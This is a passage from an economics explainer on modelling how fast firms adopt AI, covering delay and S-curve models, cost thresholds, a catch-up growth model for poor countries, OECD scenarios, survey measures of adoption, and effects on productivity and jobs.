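Both economies grow at rate g, so a chart of growth rates would show no difference between them, but the delayed one's output is always e<sup>−gD</sup> times the other's. The same delay lowers output far more when growth is fast. A ten-year delay lowers it by 18% if g is 2% a year, by 63% if g is 10%, and by 95% if g is 30%.

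If other sources of growth continue regardless of AI, g should include only AI's contribution. The delayed and undelayed economies grow at the same rate only while growth is steady. If AI raises growth from 2% to 18% over fifteen years, the delayed economy grows more slowly during those fifteen years and for D years afterward.

A fixed delay suits obstacles that take a set amount of time, such as a procurement cycle. It is less plausible for a whole economy, because every jump in capability leads to an equally sudden jump in production once the delay has passed. With a ten-year delay, if AI became able to do another 30% of tasks within one year, firms would hand all of those tasks to AI in a single year a decade later, no matter how many workers were waiting to be retrained.

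### An S-curve

The standard S-curve comes from the equation

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\kappa\,a(1-a)$$

where κ is the adoption speed. One interpretation is imitation: a measures the adopters whom others can copy, and 1 − a measures those who have yet to adopt. Adoption is fastest at the halfway point, where it proceeds at κ/4 a year. With κ = 0.3, the realised share can never rise by more than 7.5 percentage points a year.

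Integrating the equation gives

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=\kappa\,(t-t_0)$$

where t<sub>0</sub> is the date at which adoption reaches 50%. The left side equals −ln 9 when a is 10% and ln 9 when a is 90%, so the time between them is

$$t_{90}-t_{10}=\frac{2\ln 9}{\kappa}=\frac{\ln 81}{\kappa}\approx\frac{4.4}{\kappa}$$

Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% if κ is 0.3, and 4.4 years if κ is 1. Many past technologies took 15 to 30 years, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.29 to 0.15.

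The timing of adoption depends on the starting share as well as the adoption speed, κ. With κ = 0.3, the share takes 8 years to climb from 1% to 10%, but almost 16 years to reach 10% from 0.1%. If the share starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero. An error in the starting share can therefore move the whole curve by as much as a plausible error in κ.

The equation also lets a rise to 100% even if AI can do only half of all tasks. A simple repair is to make the capability share the ceiling:

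$$\frac{da}{dt}=\kappa\,a\left(1-\frac{a}{f(t)}\right)$$

This version assumes that firms can automate new tasks without going through the slow start of a new S-curve. Suppose AI can do 50% of tasks, firms have automated nearly all of them, and a new model then raises f to 100%. With κ = 0.3, firms immediately start automating the new tasks at the maximum rate, and the realised share reaches 90% in about 7 years. If the new tasks instead followed their own S-curve, starting from 1%, reaching 90% overall would take about 20 years. The shorter time is right if experience with AI carries over from one task to the next, and the longer one is right if every task needs its own integration work.

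### A cost threshold

Under a cost threshold, nobody copies anybody. Each user switches a task to AI once AI costs less than labour, with integration included:

$$c(t)+(r+\delta)\,I\le w$$

Here c is the yearly cost of running the AI, I is the one-off cost of integration, and w is the yearly labour cost that the AI saves. Multiplying I by the sum of the interest rate r and the rate δ at which the system wears out converts the integration cost into a yearly charge. The realised share is the share of tasks, weighted by the labour they use, for which the inequality holds.

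Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in labour. AI that can do it costs $400,000 a year to run, and this cost halves every year. The firm would switch after two years if integration were free, and after three if it cost $50,000 a year. If integration cost $120,000 a year, the firm would never switch, even if the AI were free to run.

Thresholds can also add up to an S-curve, as Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, shows. Let the cost of automating each task fall at the same rate λ, but let some tasks start out much more expensive than others. As costs fall, the set of profitable tasks spreads from the cheapest to the most expensive. If the logarithm of task difficulty follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with scale ν, the automated share follows the S-curve above with

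$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda}{\nu}$$

If costs halve every three years, λ is 0.23, and a κ of 0.3 implies that ν is 0.77. With that spread, a task at the 90th percentile of difficulty costs about 30 times as much to automate as one at the 10th.

Adoption can also follow an S-curve without a sharp switch. In *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, Narayanan and Pace (2025) let buyers divide their spending between an old product and a new one whose price falls exponentially. The new product's share follows an S-curve, with κ equal to the rate of price decline multiplied by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. Existing contracts and the cost of finding information make buyers less responsive at first, so these frictions flatten the curve in this framework.

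Imitation and falling costs can thus produce identical S-curves, so a modeler can't distinguish them from past adoption data alone, but they lead to different forecasts in a compute-based model. Suppose κ = 0.3 fits the data while AI costs halve every three years, and progress then speeds up until they halve every year. Going from 10% to 90% adoption still takes 14.6 years under imitation, but takes 4.9 years under thresholds. A modeler who chooses thresholds therefore assumes that faster AI progress shortens the adoption lag.

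That assumption is only partly right, because much of the integration cost is for staff and data, which needn't become cheaper when computing does. A sensible compromise is to use both mechanisms. The threshold determines p(t), the share of tasks that AI can do profitably, and p(t) replaces f(t) as the ceiling in the S-curve equation. Because the threshold already accounts for the time users spend waiting for a better price, the adoption speed κ should exclude it. Historical adoption times include that wait, so the κ of 0.15 to 0.3 taken from them would probably be too low.

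### Measuring the threshold in computer vision

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure a cost threshold, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It examined which tasks US firms could profitably automate with computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. Two of the researchers summarised it for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, using the example of a small bakery. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year would save about $14,000 a year by automating the checks, far less than a suitable vision system would cost.

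A larger bakery could spread the cost over more workers. Each baker's checks cost $2,880 a year, so a system that cost, say, $200,000 a year would break even at about 70 bakers. The researchers call this break-even point the minimum viable scale. For 414 tasks, they compared it with the size of real firms, using official wage data and a survey of how accurate the work had to be.

According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 36% of US jobs outside farming had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. Firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed work, measured by pay. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the profitable share would rise from 23% to as much as 88%. How suppliers sell AI can therefore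 matter as much for adoption as a large fall in its cost.

The study also found that some tasks would justify a system costing $100 million, while others would not justify one costing $1,000. Because of this spread, costs have to fall exponentially for the profitable share to rise linearly. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, expects vision automation to take decades to become worthwhile for firms even if costs fall by 20% a year, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

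A rough calculation supports Thompson. If a system's cost falls 20% a year, it takes about 52 years to drop from $100 million to $1,000. But *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a faster fall, of about 80% over two years, in the price of AI models of a given quality. At that pace, the same drop would take about 14 years. The price of a model is only part of the cost of a working system, so the actual time is probably between 14 and 52 years.

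The study's 23% is the share of work that was profitable to automate at one set of prices, and it doesn't refer to any period of time. Some later forecasts, including one by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, used it as an adoption rate for the next ten years. Actual adoption could be lower than 23% if firms haven't yet acted, or higher if prices have since fallen.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026), a newer estimate from an overlapping team, drops the assumption that a firm automates either all of a task or none of it. In the model, the cost of accuracy rises steeply, so a firm improves its AI until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the rest. At the firm level, work accounting for about 11% of the pay for exposed tasks is profitable to automate, mostly through partial automation. That share rises substantially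 if one system can serve the whole economy.

The newer study counts only the visual part of each task, so the fall from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between the two studies. A truck driver's vehicle inspection, for example, includes about 20 visual checks, but the driver also listens to the engine. The 11% is also out of date, because Li and colleagues took their development costs from the 2024 study and surveyed workers in late 2023. They note that firms increasingly start from general models that are good enough for some tasks without further training, so current costs may be much lower.

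The finding about partial automation is more useful to modelers than either percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that automating a share r of a task costs c × r/(1 − r), which rises without limit as r approaches 100%. If people do the rest at a cost of w(1 − r), total cost is lowest when

$$1-r=\sqrt{c/w}$$

A firm for which c is 4% of w automates 80% of the task. If AI then becomes four times cheaper, the firm automates 90%, which only halves the work left to people. A threshold model that moves whole tasks from people to AI would miss the remaining human work, which can hold back output if it is hard to replace.

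### A growth model with a ten-year lag

In August 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, which models how far poor countries would fall behind if they adopted AI later than rich ones. Latham-Proença's technical note contains the equations.

In the leading economies, which here include China, machines take over all the remaining human tasks along an S-curve that lasts 15 years. Its steepness corresponds to a κ of 0.4. The model then converts automation into growth:

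$$g+\delta=(g_0+\delta)^{1-u}\,(g_{\text{full}}+\delta)^{u}$$

Here u is the share of initial human tasks that machines have taken over, g<sub>0</sub> is the starting growth rate (2%), g<sub>full</sub> is the growth rate under full automation (18%), and δ is the depreciation rate (5%). Growth reaches 7.7% when u is 50% and 12.1% when it is 75%. The formula is a convenient way to join the two end points, and the 18% comes from a scenario by Korinek and Suh. The technical note describes it as a benchmark rather than an empirical estimate.

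Poorer economies follow the same automation curve D years later. The model explains the lag with a cost threshold. Machines cost more to use in a poor country, because of expensive finance or unreliable power, for instance, and the labour they replace is cheaper. If the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is R times worse than in the leading economies, machine costs must fall by a further factor of R before automation pays. If they halve every h years, this takes

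$$D=h\,\log_2 R$$

A tenfold disadvantage needs about 3.3 halvings, so with a halving time of three years the lag is about ten years.

The agreement with the model's central value of ten years is weak evidence for it, because nobody has measured the tenfold disadvantage. The technical note relies mostly on Comin and Mestieri's data, in which the fastest countries got the internet and personal computers about six years before the slowest, and mobile phones about eight years before. Latham-Proença then adds a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively once they have them.

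The income gap widens for as long as the leaders receive a larger boost to growth than the followers. It stops widening in year 25, when the followers complete their own transition. By then, incomes in the poorer countries are lower than they would have been with immediate adoption by a factor of

$$e^{BD}=e^{0.16\times 10}\approx 4.95$$

where B is the full boost to growth, 16 percentage points. This is the fixed-delay formula again, applied only to the growth that AI adds. For the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, the lost income has a present value of about $1.25 quadrillion, or roughly eleven years of current world output.

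The table shows the final ratio of income with immediate adoption to income with delayed adoption, calculated from the model's equations for different lags and automation ceilings.

| Lag | 50% of human tasks automated | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 years | 3.1 | 7.5 | 24.5 |

A long lag is much less harmful if automation stops halfway. Coefficient Giving's central case is full automation, which requires software to do office work and robots to do most physical work.

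The lag and the length of the transition are also linked, because both depend on how fast machine cost falls. If it halved every year instead of every three, the leaders' transition would shrink from 15 years to 5 and the lag from 10 years to 3.3. The final income ratio would then be only 1.7. A user of the online calculator can combine a very fast transition with a twenty-year lag, but that combination requires a very large cost disadvantage or an obstacle other than cost.

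A more serious objection is that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Electricity and effective computer use are still far from universal. Coefficient Giving itself points out that income per head in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. AI may repeat this pattern because poor countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which most of its gains occur (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, *AI and the global productivity divide*).

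If an adoption curve levels off before full adoption, no value of D can reproduce its effects. If the leaders automate everything while the followers automate only 50% of their human tasks, the model's growth formula implies that the leaders grow about 10 percentage points a year faster, so the income ratio doubles about every seven years. With a pure delay, the ratio would have stopped growing. Latham-Proença acknowledges the problem and treats the extra years of lag as a simple approximation.

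The ten-year lag is between rich and poor countries, whereas compute-based models of rich economies leave out the lag between capability and use within those countries. This model already includes any such wait in its 15-year transition, so a modeler shouldn't take D = 10 from it and apply it to American firms.

### Adoption scenarios from the OECD

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, take adoption paths from history and apply them to AI without modelling why firms adopt it. Filippucci and colleagues calculate the gain in each industry's total factor productivity over ten years as

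$$\text{gain per task}\times\text{share of tasks exposed to AI}\times\text{increase in adoption}$$

The gain per task is 30%, based on experiments in which AI helped people do their work. In finance, about 48% of tasks are exposed to AI. If adoption rose from 4% to 40% of firms over the decade, productivity in finance would rise by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.36, or about 5%.

The three adoption scenarios are based on how older technologies spread in the United States. Ten years after each technology became easy to use, 23% of firms had adopted electricity and 40% had adopted computers and the internet. Data on firms were lacking for mobile phones, so the researchers used the share of people who had adopted them, which was 60%. For AI, they count only firms that use it in core business functions, such as producing goods or services. In 2024 this was about 4% of US firms, compared with 9% that used AI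 for any purpose. They project that adoption in the leading countries will reach about 30% by 2034 in the slow scenario and 60% in the fast one.

If these paths are ordinary S-curves that end at 100%, κ is about 0.23 in the slow scenario and 0.36 in the fast one. Adoption would take about 19 years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms in the slow scenario and about 12 years in the fast one.

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD give every country the same adoption curve and shift only its start date to fit the country's current adoption rate, so the delay between any two countries is fixed. Mexico's rate is about 0.2%, which puts it roughly 8 years behind the United States in the fast scenario and 13 in the slow one. These lags are close to Coefficient Giving's ten years, but both estimates assume that followers eventually complete the curve. Filippucci and colleagues assume this because they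 expect the chances of catching up and of falling further behind to balance out.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, projects that AI will add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7, a group of large rich economies. The projected gain is 0.2 to 0.4 points with slow adoption, and 0.8 to 1.3 points with fast adoption and more capable AI. An earlier OECD projection, *Miracle or Myth*, put the gain in total factor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

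These forecasts are far below those of compute-based models, but slow adoption explains little of the difference. Even if every firm adopted AI and 60% of tasks were exposed, the OECD formula would give a gain of only 18% over ten years, or about 1.7% a year. The gain is small mainly because AI makes each exposed task only 30% more productive, whereas digital workers in *GATE* can increase the work done on a task many times over. The exposure measures are also based on the language models of 2023, though some scenarios allow for extra software.

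A modeler can still use the adoption paths without the productivity formula. The paths need one adjustment because they measure adoption by firm, while a(t) measures it by task. An insurer that uses AI only to settle food-spoilage claims counts as a full adopter in the OECD figures, even though people still handle all its other claims. If the average adopter has automated a quarter of the tasks that AI could do for it, 60% adoption means AI performs only 15% of those tasks across all firms.

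## Checking the lag against how firms are adopting AI

The previous section took its adoption speeds from electricity, computers and the internet. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has been spreading for about four years, long enough to estimate AI's own adoption speed and use it to correct the historical one. The result depends heavily on what the modeler counts as adoption. In figures published in 2026, the share of firms that use AI ranges from a quarter to nine tenths, while AI assists only about a twentieth of working hours.

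### Four measures of adoption

The broadest measure counts people who use AI at all. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports results from a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2026, 60.8% of respondents used generative AI. The survey also asks people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The tracker's August figure for use at work is lower, at 40.5%. This may be noise, since the share also fell in late 2024 before recovering.

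Frequent use is less common but growing. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, half used AI at work and 28% used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

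A second measure counts firms that report any use of AI. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 20,000 reply. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows that 24.6% said yes for the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

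The wording of the question has changed twice. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. A broader question raised the figure to 17% almost immediately. From October 19, 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

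The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs, and about 41% of these firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. If the ratio between those two shares was the same in October 2026, firms using AI accounted for about 44% of employment. A growth model needs the employment-weighted figure because larger firms produce more output.

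Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them. Ramp, a corporate card provider, found that 55.9% of its US business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026, though a single subscription was enough to count. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. That use can be light, as the executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

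The third measure is the share of work that involves AI. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the survey by Bick and his colleagues to report that generative AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. The tracker's figure for August is 5.3%. In the second quarter, 39.2% of workers had used AI for work in the past week. If these users worked average hours, AI assisted about 16% of their time, or about six hours of a 40-hour week.

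The same survey asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed, and which of those tasks they regularly completed with AI's help. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls this AI use widespread but shallow. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

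AI companies can observe use directly, but only among their own customers. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) found that firms in the top tenth for AI usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens (pieces of text) per active user as typical firms, and that the gap is widening. Token counts exaggerate the difference in useful work, since an agent may write thousands of tokens while checking its own steps. Companies also sort conversations into tasks, usually without knowing the user's occupation. The working paper behind the St. Louis Fed article, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), finds that this method assigns too many conversations to activities that many occupations share. Anthropic's estimate of the gap between capability and use, described in the first section, relies on such data.

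The fourth measure is production that firms have reorganised around AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures this using annual reports rather than a survey. Large listed US companies must file these reports with the securities regulator, and false statements in them are illegal. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the paragraphs about AI and scored each firm from 1 (no mention of using it) to 5 (AI "deeply embedded across business functions and operations"). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5, another 10% scored 4, for use in production with an expected financial result, and 45% were still at the pilot stage. Half of technology firms scored 5, compared with 4% of financial firms and 6% of the rest, and no insurer scored 5.

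These scores measure what a firm writes about AI, which can differ from what it does. Netflix scores 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it uses machine learning to choose what to recommend to viewers. Nvidia scores 5 in every year, largely because its customers buy its chips for AI. Tyson Foods fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024, although it is unlikely to have dismantled its AI within a year. Industry averages, however, correlate well with the Census results (0.76) and with Ramp's payments data (0.87 in 2025), so the scores are more reliable for comparing industries than for judging a single firm.

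The share of work hours comes closest of the four to the realised automation share. It overstates automation when it counts an hour in which AI only tidied an email, and understates it by leaving out work that agents do without a person working at the time, such as the policy and weather checks in Allianz's Project Nemo.

### Fitting the S-curve to the Census series

The 24 Census surveys between November 2025 and early October 2026 used the same wording, so they can serve as a worked example. If adoption a follows an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling K, then

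$$\ln\frac{a}{K-a}=\kappa\,(t-t_0)$$

and the left side rises in a straight line whose slope is the adoption speed, κ. With a ceiling of 100%, the first survey (17.3%) gives ln(0.173/0.827) = −1.56 and the last (24.6%) gives −1.12. The rise of 0.44 took 0.88 years, so κ is 0.50. A regression line through all 24 surveys gives the same value. On this curve half of US firms use AI by early 2029, and 90% by mid-2033.

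With a ceiling of 50%, the regression gives a κ of 0.67, and with a ceiling of 30% it gives 1.28. The surveys can hardly distinguish a 100% ceiling from a 50% ceiling yet. By October 2027 the curve reaches 34% with a 100% ceiling and 32% with a 50% ceiling, a difference that noise in a few surveys could hide. Five years later the two curves reach 86% and 49%.

A 30% ceiling looks unlikely because adoption has been speeding up, when it should already be slowing as it approaches that level. Even with a 100% ceiling, κ rises from 0.43 between the first and middle thirds of the surveys to 0.58 between the middle and last thirds.

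The next table repeats the exercise for the other measures. The first two rows use regressions, and the last two use only the first and last observations, with 2022 as the starting year for the S&P 500. Figures in brackets are the years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

| Measure | Latest share in the fit | κ, ceiling of 100% | κ, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | 24.6% | 0.50 (8.8) | 0.67 (6.5) |
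| Workers using generative AI for their job | 45.2% | 0.35 (12.6) | 0.98 (4.5) |
| Work hours with AI assistance | 6.3% | 0.26 (17) | 0.27 (16) |
| S&P 500 firms with deep integration | 11.4% | 0.46 (9.5) | 0.50 (8.8) |

The assumed ceiling strongly affects the estimate of κ for workers, whose share is already close to 50%, but barely affects the estimate for work hours, whose share is far below that level. The choice of measure matters in every case. If the tracker's August figures are comparable with the earlier ones, adding them lowers κ for workers from 0.35 to 0.28 (with a 100% ceiling) and halves κ for work hours, to about 0.13.

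Changes in survey wording can also distort the estimate. Under the old Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in October 2025, which also implies a κ of about 0.5. So the new wording changed the measured level of adoption much more than its measured speed. Joining the two series would give a κ of 0.70, because the calculation would treat the change of wording as real adoption.

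To combine a speed measured for AI with a historical one, a modeler can average their logarithms:

$$\ln\kappa_{\text{new}}=w\ln\kappa_{\text{AI}}+(1-w)\ln\kappa_{\text{hist}},\qquad w=\frac{s_{\text{hist}}^2}{s_{\text{hist}}^2+s_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

Here s is the uncertainty of each estimate, so the more certain one gets more weight. Using the regression error from the Census fit for s<sub>AI</sub> would be a mistake, because that error is tiny and would put almost all the weight on the new data, when the main uncertainty is which measure to use. Many past technologies imply a κ of 0.15 to 0.29, with a midpoint of about 0.21. With equal weights, the updated κ is 0.23 using work hours, so adoption takes about 19 years to go from 10% to 90%. Using the Census series, κ is 0.32 and adoption takes about 14 years.

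The work-hours figure is better suited to a model of output, though it is less precise. The starting share needs to be chosen just as carefully. Starting from 6.3% of hours with a κ of 0.26, the halfway point is more than ten years away, compared with less than three years using the Census series.

### Whether AI speeds its own adoption

Some people expect κ itself to rise. A worker who wants to try AI already has a computer and an internet connection, while an office that wanted personal computers in the 1980s had to buy them. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Agents can also work inside software a firm already has, and OpenAI reports that its heaviest users are the ones connecting agents to their companies' data and tools. The most ambitious version of the argument is that AI will also do the integration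 work, connecting itself to the old claims system and writing the staff's training material.

How much that would help depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Let s be the share of integration time that AI can take over, and m the number of times faster that AI does it. If adoption speeds up in proportion, it becomes

$$\kappa'=\frac{\kappa}{1-s+s/m}$$

If AI takes over half of the integration time (s = 50%) and works ten times faster, κ rises 1.8-fold. Even infinitely fast AI could only double κ, because people would still need the other half of the time to negotiate contracts, agree on who is responsible for mistakes and get used to new jobs. If s is 90%, the same AI raises κ more than fivefold. Much of the dispute depends on s, which none of the surveys above measures.

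Recent data give some support to the optimists. Yu and colleagues note that 19.8% of US businesses used AI in late April 2026 and 23.0% expected to be using it within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. Earlier, firms had overestimated adoption. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The faster growth in 2026 could come from AI helping firms adopt it, but it could also come from better models or from firms copying one another.

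AI use may also grow faster as workers gain experience. The St. Louis Fed found that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and that some workers use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. If experience is the cause, the many recent beginners will use AI for more tasks over the next few years even if no new firm adopts it. But people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it, so selection may explain part of the pattern.

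Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, makes a different argument, that slow adoption hardly matters once AI is powerful enough. He imagines AI that can do everything people can, including physical work through robots, so that potential output doubles every year. Actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, which means that half of any given gap would remain after 20 years. After five years potential output is 32 times its starting level, and even this slow catch-up has more than doubled actual output. In general, if potential output grows at rate g and the economy closes the gap at rate λ, actual output ends up following the same path with a delay of

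$$D=\frac{\ln(1+g/\lambda)}{g}$$

The delay is 18 years if potential output grows by 5% a year, but only 4.4 years if it doubles every year.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies the lag to output. If the lag applies to tasks, AI takes over 3.5% of the tasks that people still do each year, and performs 16% of all tasks after five years. With a substitution parameter of −1 and unlimited AI for those tasks, the formula from the first section then gives output of 1.4 times its starting level, compared with 2.3 times in Cunningham's version, because the 84% of tasks that people still do limit output. His version fits better if new, fully automated firms can take customers from old ones, because the whole chain of tasks then switches to AI at once.

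Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect adoption to stay slow because firms are cautious where mistakes are dangerous, and because organisations change only as fast as the people in them. The task data fit the first reason. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a common measure of exposure to AI predicts 61%. People also use AI less than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance, tasks where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most.

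Yet health care and social assistance businesses use AI more than average. In the survey to October 4, 27.6% of them used it, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. Within the sector, doctors' offices and other outpatient providers were about twice as likely to use it as nursing homes and similar facilities. A clinic can presumably use AI for letters and billing long before it uses it for prescriptions. Adoption in health care is slow for particular tasks rather than across the sector, which a model with one adoption speed per sector can't represent.

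Caution can also produce a slow start followed by a fast middle. Yu and colleagues cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of technologies that might cause a disaster. Gradual adoption is the best policy in the model because early users reveal the risks, and each year without an accident makes the next adopter more confident. A κ fitted to the early years would then be too low, or too high if a serious accident occurred.

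### Effects on output so far

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, the effect should be visible in output per hour. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports a survey that asks people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The time saved rose from 1.4% of all work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If every saved hour went into extra output, AI would be adding about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, but workers surely take some of that time as leisure.

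The saving on each assisted hour is already large. Workers use AI for 6.3% of their total hours and save 2.2% of the total, so an hour of work with AI replaces about an hour and 21 minutes without it, a gain of 35%. This is close to the gains that *AI and jobs* reports from direct tests of AI, which are 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. The economy-wide effect is therefore small mainly because people use AI for few of their hours.

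However, the time saved per assisted hour has not grown, even though the models have improved a great deal. It was 23 minutes at the start of the series and 21 minutes in mid-2026. This counts against the view that agents have moved most users from getting help to handing work over. But the question may not capture such a change, because its top answer is "more than 4" extra hours, so someone whose agents do thirty hours of work a week gives the same answer as someone who saves five.

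Firms' own reports are consistent with a small effect. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years, again about half a percentage point a year. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes every few months, but their investment plans presumably reflect these expectations.

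Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. But outside the technology sector, firms' profit margins were about 3 percentage points lower while they were piloting AI than when they made no mention of using it, and about 13 points higher once they had integrated it deeply. The 13-point figure is especially weak evidence of what AI would do for an ordinary company, because very few of these firms have integrated AI deeply and a firm that is doing well can better afford an ambitious AI project.

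### Effects on jobs and on young workers

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Two years earlier, slightly more firms had reported a change, although far fewer were using AI.

Announced job cuts give a different impression. Yu and colleagues list about 30,000 at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell in the first quarter of 2026, and report that almost all the companies listed gave restructuring around AI as the main reason. They find no large-scale fall in headcount among S&P 500 firms, but their data end in 2025, before these cuts. A company may also prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

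The clearest signs of an effect are among people at the start of their careers. *AI and jobs* reports that US companies which adopted AI reduced their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, while studies in Denmark found effects smaller than 1%. On online freelance markets, demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Freelance clients can switch to AI from one job to the next without retraining staff or giving notice, so these markets may show what happens when most of the frictions that slow adoption are missing.

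A 13% fall in junior hiring is compatible with executives reporting no change in employment. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of a firm's staff and half of them are new each year. Hiring 13% fewer of them would then reduce headcount by about 0.5% in the first year, which few executives would notice or attribute to AI.

A firm that cuts jobs only by not replacing people who leave can shrink a department no faster than people leave it. If a fifth of claims handlers leave each year, halving the department takes about three years, even if AI could do all of their work today.

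## Adding intangible capital that firms must build first

US workers use AI in about 5% of their working hours, with little visible effect on productivity. One reason may be that many firms are still building the intangible capital they need to use it well. Intangible capital is the redesigned processes, training, data and software that make a technology useful to a firm. Accounts mostly do not record it as investment. An insurer that spends a year teaching its claims handlers to supervise AI agents gains a valuable asset, but its accounts record only the year's wages.

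*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this gap in the accounts distorts productivity statistics. That distortion doesn't delay output, so a growth model needs intangible capital only if firms are actually short of it and can't build it quickly.

### How unrecorded investment distorts productivity

Statisticians estimate growth in total factor productivity as the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain:

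$$g_{A}=g_Y-s_K\,g_K-s_L\,g_L$$

Each g is a growth rate, and s<sub>K</sub> and s<sub>L</sub> are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Now suppose firms also produce an investment good that nobody records. The statisticians then miss an output, the intangible investment I<sub>U</sub> that firms make this year, and an input, the stock K<sub>U</sub> that they built in earlier years. The resulting error is

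$$g_A^{\text{measured}}-g_A^{\text{true}}=\frac{rK_U}{Y}\,g_{K_U}-\frac{zI_U}{Y}\,g_{I_U}$$

where r is what a unit of the stock earns each year and z is what a new unit costs. The first term is growth that comes from the hidden stock, which statisticians credit to productivity. The second is growth in output that they never counted.

When a technology is new, the stock is close to zero and investment in it is growing fast, so the second term dominates and measured productivity growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing and adding to output, and measured growth is too high. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, somewhat like the letter J.

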